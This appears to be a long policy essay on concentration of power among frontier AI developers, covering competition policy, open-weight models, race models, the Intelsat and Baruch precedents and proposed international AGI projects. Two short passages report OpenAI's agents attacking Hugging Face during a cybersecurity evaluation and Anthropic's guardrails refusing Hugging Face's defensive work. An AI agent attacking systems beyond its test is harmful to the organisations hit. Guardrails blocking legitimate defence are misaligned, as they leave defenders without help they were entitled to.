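Figures for ordinary businesses fit the slow-diffusion account. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI, measured by the same Census question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, half of all firms would use AI in a little under five years. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported some effect on earnings before interest and tax, the same share as a year earlier, although the share of companies with revenue above $1 billion that were scaling up AI agents had grown from 27% to 40%. The 37% figure may miss some change, because it would stay the same if companies that already saw a small effect began to see a large one.

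The leading developers' revenue fits this view less well. Grogan put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025. By the end of July 2026 it had passed $65 billion, according to an unnamed source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). In September Axios, also citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. Customers do not usually spend so much more on one company's product when they can get the same thing almost free elsewhere.

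Despite their fast-growing revenue, neither company was profitable when Grogan wrote. With both growing this fast, there was also no single winner. Heavy spending by a minority of firms, such as software companies, could explain why developers' sales grew so quickly while adoption across the economy rose slowly.

Another problem is that customers and independent researchers cannot examine a powerful model that a company holds back from general release, though holding it back may protect the public. Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI's benefits and risks arise when it is deployed, not when it is developed, which gives society many opportunities to intervene. In September 2026 OpenAI restricted the full cyber capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers, according to Axios. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned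 release of the next version after internal safety tests.

In an August 2026 investigation, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, described how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The attack showed that a model can do harm before its release. Kapoor and Narayanan could fairly reply that the failure lay in the barriers around the agents, which people can strengthen. But those barriers were part of a developer's testing programme, over which customers, courts and most regulators have little influence.

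### What would count against this view

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close. Amodei says AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies. Writing code is only part of research, but Kapoor and Narayanan's reassurance now needs fresh evidence. They also think obstacles outside the AI system would remain even if AI did improve itself, so they would probably want to see rapid effects across the economy before giving up the thesis.

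A single impressive model would not change their minds, and they told readers that GPT-5's disappointing performance was no reason to become more sympathetic to their view. They plan to turn their leaderboard for AI agents into an early-warning system for capabilities that could transform particular fields. If agents developed those capabilities and large effects followed within months, the diffusion argument would be seriously weakened.

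Some of their predictions can be checked sooner. They expect 2027 to look much like 2025, and they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving money away is not necessarily against a person's interest, so the prediction about persuasion has not clearly failed, but it looks less likely to hold than it did.

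Grogan writes that the pattern he describes does not depend on whether the courts uphold Anthropic's exclusion, so neither verdict would test his claim much. It would count more against him if a government relied on one developer for its most sensitive work, or if customers kept paying a large premium for one company's model when close equivalents cost far less. The argument from self-interest would look weak if two leading developers merged and neither their rivals nor the authorities managed to stop them.

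## The case for keeping any one developer from winning

Pluralists think it too risky to rely on jealous rivals and officials to stop one developer from winning. They want law and public money to keep several strong developers in the field, so that none gains a lead the others cannot close. Part of their case is much older than AI. The framers of the American constitution set Congress, president and courts against one another because they thought rival power was the best check on power. Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the data company Databricks, applies a similar idea to frontier developers in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously and thinks many of the people running the leading laboratories are thoughtful, but he writes that "good intentions are not a governance system".

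Rivals also find each other's mistakes. Konwinski credits progress in medicine, aviation and engineering to people who could openly challenge assumptions. Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, add a mathematical argument, Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. If each member of a group is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. Five AI models that each answered 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, with independent errors, would be right by majority vote about 84% of the time. If all five had learned the same mistakes from the same text, the figure would stay at 70%. Grogan thinks models' similarity makes them easy to swap, but it would also make them worse at correcting one another.

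Customers can also leave a bad supplier if there is another. Hugging Face did so during the attack by OpenAI's agents, after the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to identify its work as defensive. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the company then contained the attack "very quickly" with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. With only one supplier, Hugging Face would have had to wait for it to relent. But being able to switch suppliers only helps customers, not people harmed by a model they never used.

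### Mergers and exclusive contracts

Competition authorities can review a merger before the companies complete it, and move to block it or make them sell part of the business first. In AI they would have to count computing power, leading researchers and unreleased models as well as sales, because a developer can lead in capability while selling little. Some hiring and licensing deals would need the same review, since a company that hires a rival's best people and licenses its technology has absorbed much of the rival without buying it.

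Exclusive contracts can shut rivals out too. If one developer reserved most of a chipmaker's output for the next two years, others might be unable to train a competing model. Regulators could limit the length of such contracts, ban clauses that stop a supplier from serving anyone else, and require cloud companies to offer capacity to all developers on the same terms. They would have to be careful with investments such as Microsoft's in OpenAI and Amazon's in Anthropic, which keep two competing developers funded but also give each cloud company a reason to favour its partner.

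These rules would do little about a developer that won through its own research, without buying anybody or signing an exclusive contract.

### Duties to give access and to interoperate

A duty to give access would require a dominant developer to serve everyone, including its competitors, at the same price and quality. It would prevent the sort of conduct Konwinski describes at Anthropic, which had a policy that could silently degrade some answers to users who appeared to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make.

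Interoperability means different companies' products work together. Konwinski's model is the internet, where Vint Cerf helped develop protocols that let separate networks communicate and Tim Berners-Lee designed a web that anyone could build on. An equivalent duty in AI might require common formats for instructions, stored conversations and connections to other software, so customers could move their agents from one AI model to another.

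Quirke and colleagues propose a system in which "judge" models would rate other models on qualities such as factual accuracy, legality and bias, and a "router" would send each question to whichever model suited it best. A small developer with an excellent legal model could then reach customers who had never heard of it. But whoever ran the most popular router would become a gatekeeper too. Several of the researchers work for Martian, which develops routers.

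Access also affects how fast rivals catch up. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of another company's model, which takes much less computing power than training from scratch. In a statement on open-weight models that Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei wrote that distillation could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. He wants governments to crack down on industrial-scale distillation. A pluralist might welcome the narrower gap, though perhaps not the copying. Rivals can only distil a model they can use, so they could not catch up this way with a developer that kept its best model in-house.

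### Open-weight models and the attacker

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot raise the price or cut anyone off. Even people who prefer a closed model benefit, because they have something to fall back on. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and, eleven days later, published its weights. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes its performance as frontier-level. News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026) puts its size at 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, so most people would still have to rent access from a company that owned the machines, though they could choose which company to rent from.

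Some American officials wanted to restrict Chinese models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies published a letter opposing "premature restrictions" on open weights, and within two weeks it had more than 270 signatories, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. OpenAI joined within days, but Anthropic did not. Many signatories had a commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, and start-ups wanted models cheaper than the closed ones.

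The main objection is that open weights also help attackers. Amodei accepts that they strengthen competition for some uses, and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But developers can hardly monitor how people use an open-weight model or maintain its guardrails, and they cannot withdraw it. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while defence would take years even if it went well. He opposes a ban and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. This would suit Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the point about biology doesn't depend on who makes it. The letter's signatories had already pointed out that attackers can breach closed models too, and that outsiders may be unable to detect when those models fail.

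Pluralists can answer with staged access, in which defenders get a model before the public does. Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a vetted list in April 2026. *Amodei and Altman Got the AI Gate They Wanted*, a Tech Trenches blog post hostile to both companies, reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in June to about twenty organisations, each approved by the American government. A head start helps if defenders can finish their work in time. Software companies can often repair a flaw within weeks, but a country might need years to prepare for a new virus. Staged access might therefore never lead to open release for the most dangerous biological capabilities.

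Another answer is to share such models only with trusted bodies, such as legislatures, courts and auditors. In the story of Apex AI, the president had no source of advice independent of the company whose merger was under review. A legislature with secure access to several developers' best models could have checked the forecast that made the president back down. If it had access only to Apex's, it too would have lacked independent advice. Each body that held a copy would be a target for thieves, and someone would have to decide which bodies to trust.

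### A research commons

Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, and Konwinski complains that the universities behind many of the field's breakthroughs can hardly get access to the systems that resulted. He proposes a research commons that would give scientists from many organisations frontier-scale computing power, state-of-the-art models and technical support. Governments, philanthropists and willing companies would pay for it. In a similar public computing scheme, a public body could buy or rent the machines, and independent reviewers could choose which projects got time on them.

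Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest laboratories' budgets, but he hopes that having fewer resources would push its researchers towards new designs and safety techniques that those laboratories overlook. With a smaller budget, the commons would be better able to help society see what a dominant developer was doing than to replace that developer. Scientists who had never worked on frontier models would struggle to audit one, and those who hoped for a job at the developer might hesitate to criticise it. The commons could give scientists experience with frontier models and employ them independently of the developer.

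The commons would still need models to study. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026) that losing access to Chinese open-weight models would be a big problem for research, because researchers can modify and study them more freely than closed ones. If the commons relied on frontier companies to lend it their models, the companies could withdraw access just when it found something embarrassing. A law requiring the companies to provide access would make the commons more independent.

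### Data centres in several democracies

In June 2026, the American government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models (Ars Technica, *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban*, 2026). The foreign users who lost access had no vote in the United States. Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 two weeks later (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

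Spreading data centres across several democracies would mean that no single government could switch off everyone's access to AI, or seize all the machines to dominate the others. But a data centre in France that ran an American company's closed model might still be subject to American orders. To secure its access, the host country would need people able to run the system, and either a copy of the weights or an agreement that guaranteed continued service. It would also need replacement chips, which American export controls could block. Open-weight models would help, since a country could keep using a copy it already had.

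### Access for everyone, from one company

OpenAI offers a different remedy. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that either a few companies could hold the power of superintelligence, or people could hold it in a decentralised way. He promises that OpenAI will resist the consolidation of power by giving everyone access to AI. He also writes that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes, not by laboratories alone.

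The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that Altman does not propose a range of competing providers. OpenAI could put AI in everyone's hands and remain the central supplier. If it won and gave everyone on Earth a personal AGI, the goal Altman and Pachocki (2026) set for it in *Built for broad benefit*, the four tests show that much would still depend on whether there were other suppliers.

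Billions of users would see much of what OpenAI's released model did, but nothing of a better model that OpenAI kept for its own research. Rival developers could not inspect that model either, but they would employ experts who could recognise a suspicious jump in OpenAI's products and who did not depend on OpenAI for a salary. Having several developers makes it easier to see what each one is doing, but inspection would still need legal force.

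Universal access to a sole supplier's model could make that supplier harder to stop, because an order to shut down the model would interrupt hospitals, schools and perhaps the government that issued the order. If there were several suppliers, customers could switch to another, much as the United States replaced Anthropic with OpenAI for federal work within a day.

A sole supplier would be harder to correct, because people who disliked its values could complain but could not switch to another. Democratic decisions might make up for this if they were binding, but *Our principles* does not specify who would make them, how, or what would happen if OpenAI disagreed. Altman also writes that OpenAI may change its principles, and he can imagine periods when it has to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". He promises to be open about such changes, which would help people notice them but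 not prevent them.

If one company won, everyone would share in the gains for as long as it chose to keep its service cheap and good. Competition protects customers better, because a supplier that raises its prices loses business. It does less for people who have lost their wages and cannot buy much at any price. Altman acknowledges that governments may need new economic models to let everyone take part.

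Altman's later statements are closer to pluralism. In June he and Jakub Pachocki wrote that many companies, communities and countries should be able to "build, benefit, and hold power". News Anyway reports that he said on the Relentless podcast in July that it would be "very, very bad" if a single company or government controlled AI. ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview* (2026) quotes posts from 14 September in which he named "one lab ending up with too much power" as a danger. The next day he said the world was "right to be afraid" of AI companies gaining undue influence over the economy and people's worldviews (Constantin, 2026, *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says*).

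None of these statements commits OpenAI to limiting its own lead. OpenAI has published the weights of two models, according to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*, but it sells access to its best models without releasing their weights. It also aims to build an automated AI researcher, which is one of the likelier ways for a developer to get far ahead of the others. A company in a close race has good reason to say that nobody should win, so how OpenAI acted if it gained a large lead would be better evidence of its position than what it says now.

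### Does rivalry make developers careless?

The other main objection to pluralism is that a developer afraid of losing will neglect safety. Quirke and colleagues, who favour having many models, concede that frontier companies in a winner-take-all competition have an incentive to test too little and under-report risks so they can release sooner. Adding rivals could strengthen that incentive.

The usual reply is to impose common safety rules. If every developer must run the same tests before release, none can gain time by skipping them. Altman said in September that he would welcome consistent federal requirements and liked the idea of independent auditors. According to La Nación's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI*, he also said that American competitive pressure could not justify recklessness and that no company should make its safety depend on what its rivals did. Common rules would be less necessary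 if companies could be trusted to follow that last principle.

The companies agree less about the details. Axios reports that Anthropic backed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. Weeks later OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions.

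David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, argues that strict safety rules could entrench the largest companies, which can most easily afford to comply, and leave them with fewer rivals. Amodei would address this by testing only the most capable models and exempting those built by start-ups and universities. That protects small developers at first, but one that neared the frontier would have to pay for the tests just as it became a serious competitor. Public funding for testing could lower this barrier.

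Rivals also need to cooperate on safety without agreeing to stop competing. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back production, and a joint promise to delay dangerous models might look like one. Altman said that developers need not wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work on shared standards. That is plausible for test methods and incident reports, but less so for an agreement about who may train which models and when. National rules would not bind foreign developers, and Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective.

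### What pluralists have not answered

Pluralists have no good answer yet to a developer that pulls ahead through its own research and keeps the result to itself. Merger control applies only to mergers, interoperability rules apply to products on sale, and open weights depend on somebody choosing to publish. A government could order the leader to share its unreleased model with competitors, but that might spread dangerous capabilities. It could order the leader to wait for competitors to catch up, but a foreign rival might overtake it. Neither Konwinski nor Altman explains who should have the authority to make that choice.

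It is also unclear how many developers would be enough, or how independent they would have to be. Five companies could look like healthy competition and still fail together if they all bought Nvidia's chips, rented data centres from the same cloud companies and answered to the same government. Even if they were fully independent, the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe would remain, because people could choose between suppliers and still have little leverage if none of the suppliers needed their work.

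## The case for a single project under public or international control

If one developer may pull ahead whatever competition authorities do, governments could choose the winner in advance and make it accountable to the public. Supporters would merge most of the leading AI efforts into one project that governments own, direct or closely regulate. They argue first that such a project would be safer, because without close rivals it would have less reason to cut corners.

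### How a race reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this fear. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a fixed maximum, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

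Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues define e as hostility, but it can also represent the size of the prize, since the losers are worse off when the winner keeps more for itself.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Each of n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it expects to gain εse/µ. But it is also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

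s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. At that point no team can do better by changing its own choice alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium.

With µ set to 1, the formula gives these chances of disaster:

| | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's success is as bad as a disaster (e = 1) | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| A rival's success is half as bad (e = 0.5) | 0% | 33% | 60% |

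Merging five teams into two helps, and so does making defeat less harmful to the losing team. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge, and suggest reducing enmity by building trust and sharing discoveries.

The results depend heavily on µ, which nobody has measured. If µ were 5, so that skill mattered much more than skipping precautions, every figure in the table would be zero. Adding teams can also reduce the risk. If each team knew only its own capability, with µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster would be 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams skip precautions in that case, and a weak team is less likely to come first when it has more competitors.

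Information can also make a race more dangerous. With two teams and both µ and e at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone's. A team that finds out it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has less room for caution. Society needs to see what developers can do, but this danger is a reason to let inspectors see some of it without telling competitors.

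In the model, any AI that works as intended is a success, even if its owner uses it to rule everyone else. The model therefore supports having fewer teams to prevent accidents, but it gives no reason to trust the team that remains.

### A prize for coming second

The economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri modelled who would enter a winner-take-all AI race. In an article republished by UNU-MERIT, a United Nations University institute, Naudé explains that only the most competitive teams would take part, because research is expensive and each team has little chance of winning. In a hypothetical example, if entry cost $10 billion and victory were worth $100 billion, a team would need a 10% chance of winning to break even, so the race could support at most ten equally good teams. A $200 billion prize could support twenty. A bigger prize can therefore reduce safety in two ways, by attracting more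 teams and by making each one more afraid to lose.

Naudé concluded that making the competition less intense was more urgent than reducing the number of teams. Governments could offer a second prize by promising to buy an AI system that fell somewhat short of superintelligence. If the winner received $60 billion and the runner-up $40 billion, finishing first would be worth only $20 billion more than finishing second, so a team would gain less by cutting corners. Governments could also tax the winner according to how safe its AI was, up to a rate that amounted to nationalisation.

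When Naudé wrote, very few groups, if any, seemed to be investing in superintelligence, but several of the world's richest companies now say they are building it. A tax on the winner would also apply only after someone had won, when a company with superintelligence might be able to refuse to pay. Supporters of a single project would put development under public or international control before anyone wins.

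### Why they want governments in charge

Whoever runs the first AGI project will decide what its AI systems obey. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that in a company this decision would fall to the chief executive or the board, and that corporate governance was not designed to control political power. A chief executive might outwit the board before AGI is built and ignore it afterwards. Even a board that kept control would answer only to shareholders, who are a small part of society. Since a government would probably step in anyway, Forethought thinks it would be better to plan the intervention than to rush it.

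Forethought would rather have several governments control the project than one, because the others could resist if one became authoritarian. It would start with a coalition of democracies rather than the whole world, partly because the United States would be unlikely to accept a global vote. It also argues that replacing one ruler with a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. This shows why avoiding a dictator matters most, but it would do little to satisfy the billions left out, whose interests may differ from those of the voters.

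### The atomic bomb and the Baruch Plan

The United States twice had to decide whether to share control of the atomic bomb, first with its allies and then with everyone. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, recalls that Britain and Canada gave research and some scientists to the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb. The Americans shut them out of decisions and refused them the weapon after the war. Roosevelt and Churchill had signed agreements on cooperation, but Congress outlawed sharing nuclear secrets in 1946. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

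In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, President Truman's representative, presented a plan for international control of atomic energy to a United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onward, and would license and inspect the rest. It would punish countries that broke the rules, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the system was working.

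The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, with countries first banning and destroying atomic weapons, and it refused to give up its veto. Neither side would go first. The commission approved the American plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not go ahead without Soviet agreement. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, ending the American monopoly.

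Historians still debate whether softer terms would have worked. The monopoly gave the Americans time to negotiate, but it made their offer hard to trust, because they would have kept their bombs until the last stage while everyone else submitted to inspection. An AGI project that offered to share power after it had won would be hard to trust for the same reason. The British case is more worrying for America's allies today, because Britain had helped with the work and had a written promise.

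### How Intelsat divided control

Communications satellites are a more encouraging precedent. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes the history of the organisation that owned and managed the first global satellite network. In 1960 the telephone company AT&T, which already carried almost all international calls from the United States, told regulators that it planned its own satellite system. American officials expected AT&T's system to serve mainly rich countries. They wanted a global network that would win over developing countries in the Cold War, and they did not want a private monopoly.

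Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 to build a satellite communications network with other countries. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors, six represented international telecommunications companies, and six represented the general public. Two years later the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat, with COMSAT as its manager. Members put in capital and received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the resulting inventions.

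Votes depended on use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1% at the start. A cap on the votes of new members kept the US share from ever falling below 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5% from other members, so the Americans had to win over some Europeans. The requirement fell to 8.5% for budgets, contracts and launches after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

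The founders had agreed to renegotiate. New terms, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and took management away from COMSAT. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly of international satellite communications for more than a decade, while the rival Soviet system stayed small. Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later forced Intelsat's prices down, and its members privatised it in 2001.

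Intelsat shows that a country with a large technical lead may choose to share control, and may later accept a smaller share. But the United States and its partners had expected the American lead to shrink, so the United States gave up power that it was likely to lose anyway. Forethought accepts that the United States might be less willing to make such a bargain over AGI if its lead were growing. Armed forces also had their own satellites, whereas the same AGI could design medicines, plan military operations and run cyberattacks, so governments would find it much harder to share the civilian benefits without sharing the military ones.

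### Four designs for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the supply of chips. Members would need the project's approval to train models above a set size. Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips, would not be a founder because its absence might make China more willing to join.

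Belfield proposes a partnership between the American government, its allies and the AI companies. *AGI and World Government* recommends features for a project that might become a world government, but leaves some details open. Bostrom's open global investment proposal relies on ordinary company law instead of a treaty, and it belongs in this section only in its single-company version.

| Design | Who votes | Who holds the models and chips | What guards against capture from inside | What non-members get |
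|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Governments, in proportion to investment; the United States has 52% | Founders host the data centres, half of them in the United States, and each keeps part of the encrypted model | Two-thirds majorities on major decisions; kill switches | Limited access, trade and a share of the profits if they stay out of the race |
| Allied partnership | Probably no formal votes; the American government decides after consulting allies | The project's computers are in the United States; licensed bodies in partner countries may hold finished models | Congress, the courts and the allies' freedom to leave | Some test results and monitoring; no advanced chips for adversaries |
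| Interim coalition of democracies | Member governments, with fixed and weighted votes | The governing board controls the models; the location of the chips is left open | Several governments, and terms that expire | Major benefits and guarantees of their sovereignty |
| Open global investment | Shareholders, with different votes for different classes of share | The company, with data centres in several countries | Company and government check each other; possibly kill switches | Anyone who can afford shares may buy them |

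In an Intelsat for AGI, the United States would have 52% of the votes and could make most decisions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders, so any four founders could block one. These decisions include which laboratory does the work, when to release a model and what limits to put on its values, such as preventing loyalty to any one country or person. But the list does not clearly cover the use of an unreleased model for the project's own research.

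Physical control might protect the other founders better than votes. A kill switch that any one country could use would let New Zealand halt everyone's AI, while the United States could veto a shutdown that required unanimity. Bostrom suggests a rule in between, under which several countries would send regular signed messages to the data centres, and the centres would keep running only if enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a threshold of four messages, any six countries could shut the centres down by withholding theirs.

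The switches would have to survive tampering by the country that housed the data centres, which is one reason to put half of the computers outside the United States. Forethought also proposes encrypting the models so that two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them, if engineers can make this work. But the computers that run a model have to be able to read it, so encryption would protect a stored copy more easily than one in use.

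Belfield's partnership has fewer formal protections. Allies could complain or leave, but leaving would hurt the project only while it still needed their money, researchers or chip-making equipment. Once the project had AGI running on computers in the United States, an ally that left might be in Britain's position in 1946. Belfield thinks allied involvement would still help, because several governments would have to debate the evidence and could not easily be led into a secret surprise attack. He ranks his design above a purely private or purely national project for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile races and resistance to misuse. He ranks a national project first for security and his own design last for feasibility.

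The interim coalition depends on its members' willingness to renegotiate. Forethought wants temporary terms because people may understand much better how to govern a world with AGI once they have some experience of it and advice from AI. It would fix each country's votes in advance, since a country might otherwise win every election by creating millions of digital citizens. Fixed votes could become badly out of date, and a country that benefited from them would have little reason to give them up. The draft treaty requires permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, but by then the largest shareholder might also control the most powerful technology in the world.

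Bostrom's design lets foreigners own a share by investing. A project owned by the United States would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. Bostrom estimates that even if every American had an equal stake, ownership of such a project would have a worldwide Gini coefficient of about 0.96, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything. The coefficient for world share ownership is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which is also extremely unequal. People too poor to buy shares would need a government or charity to invest for them.

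Wide ownership need not mean wide control. Bostrom imagines a company with ordinary shares that carry one vote each and special shares that carry 1,000. If 1% of the shares were special, their holders would have 91% of the votes. The government could still stop a dangerous product or even halt research, but it would promise not to nationalise the company. Bostrom wants this promise because investors, including rival countries, would otherwise have no reason to trust that they would get their money. The promise would also remove one way to replace a bad winner.

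### When the rivals merge

*Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) examines what would be lost if Western developers combined. Hadshar and Davidson think it very unclear whether this would be good or bad overall. According to Forethought's summary, they tentatively guess that it would be bad because it would increase the risk of concentrated power. Hadshar also co-wrote the Intelsat study, which does not claim that an international project is the right approach.

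A merger would remove the developers best able to check one another. Customers would have no other supplier, and researchers who disliked the project's methods could not take their ideas to a competitor. No independent team would have enough experience of frontier AI to notice when the project's managers were hiding something. Public ownership could make this worse, because the government that ought to investigate the project would also be running it. In the story of Apex AI, the American government created the dominant developer by merging the industry.

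It is also uncertain whether a merger would slow the race with China. A combined Western project might be far enough ahead to take its time, but China might speed up after seeing the United States and its allies treat AGI as a matter of national power. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, if four Western companies and one Chinese project compete with µ at 1 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60%. If the Western companies merge and nothing else changes, it falls to zero. But if the merger also convinces each side that defeat would be as bad as a disaster, e rises to 1 and the chance falls only to 50%, despite there being three fewer competitors.

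Theft is another difficulty. A single project has fewer places to guard but more worth stealing, and an international one has more people who could leak. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it might be impossible to stop the technology from spreading. The Manhattan Project had the same problem on a smaller scale. Belfield calls Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship, perhaps the most important of the project's Soviet spies. Several others were American, so excluding allies would not have kept the secret.

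Supporters of a single project reply that its member countries could check one another as competitors would, because each would fear being overpowered by the others and would insist on safeguards. This is plausible when the partners have something the leader needs. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to withhold the most advanced chip-printing machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Partners that contributed only money would be easier to ignore. The partners' representatives would also need their own engineers and direct access to the models. Otherwise, they would be voting on information that the project's managers had chosen for them.

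Another reply is that separate companies give less protection than they seem to. A government could seize five companies in its territory almost as easily as one, and it might do so in a crisis, with no foreign partners to object. A treaty agreed beforehand could at least give other countries votes, data centres and off switches. This is a good argument against a hasty national takeover, but a weaker one against leaving the companies separate and putting stronger checks on the government.

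Governments could also merge only part of the work. A public project might train the most capable general models and then license them to competing companies, which would adapt them and sell the results. Its rules would forbid it to sell services itself or to use its models for political influence. Users would then have a choice of suppliers, and no developer would have to race to train the next model. But every company would still depend on the same source, so whoever controlled the licences could punish a critic by cutting off access.

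Forethought tentatively prefers an international project to the other options it considers feasible, though it worries about bureaucracy and the concentration of power. It admits that its proposal is far from current politics and is more likely to succeed if American leaders come to expect rapid recursive self-improvement. Leaders who expected this would be willing to offer more for allies' chips and researchers, but they would also have more to gain by keeping the result for themselves. The allies would have the most bargaining power before the project had AGI, while it still depended on their chips and researchers.

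## The case for a responsible leader that binds itself

A treaty like Forethought's would take years to negotiate, and developers are not waiting for one. Some people therefore hope that a responsible actor will take the lead in AI and accept limits on how it uses that lead. Some want this leader to be a coalition of democracies, which would keep autocracies from taking the lead first. Others would rely on a careful company that restricts itself.

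### Democracies in front

The best-known argument for a democratic lead is Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Amodei fears that AI could free autocrats from their dependence on human soldiers, police and informers, and could let one country overpower all the others. He is not sure nuclear deterrence would prevent this, because AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches, and a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never reach a moment when a nuclear response seemed justified. He thinks other countries would need AI about as powerful as the attacker's to defend themselves, and recursive self-improvement might make the leader harder and harder to catch. He concludes that an autocracy must not reach that stage first.

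He would therefore refuse to sell chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the Chinese government, and would supply AI to the armed forces and intelligence services of democracies. If those democracies achieved predominance, they could defend themselves and contain autocracies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier essay in which he hoped for an "eternal 1991", where democracies would keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

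Amodei does not fully trust democracies. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. Democracies have safeguards against using their armies and spies on their own citizens, but those safeguards work partly because many people would have to cooperate, and AI tools need few operators. He would ban mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He would allow autonomous weapons under close scrutiny, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive, so that a handful of people could not run a drone army alone.

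The coalition's members would have to enforce these limits on themselves. A legislature can repeal a surveillance law by a simple majority, which is one reason to prefer the constitutional amendment that Amodei says he might support. Foreigners would have no say in either the law or the amendment. Amadori and colleagues also doubt whether a state that won the race could remain internally stable, and its form of government matters a great deal if nobody outside can challenge it.

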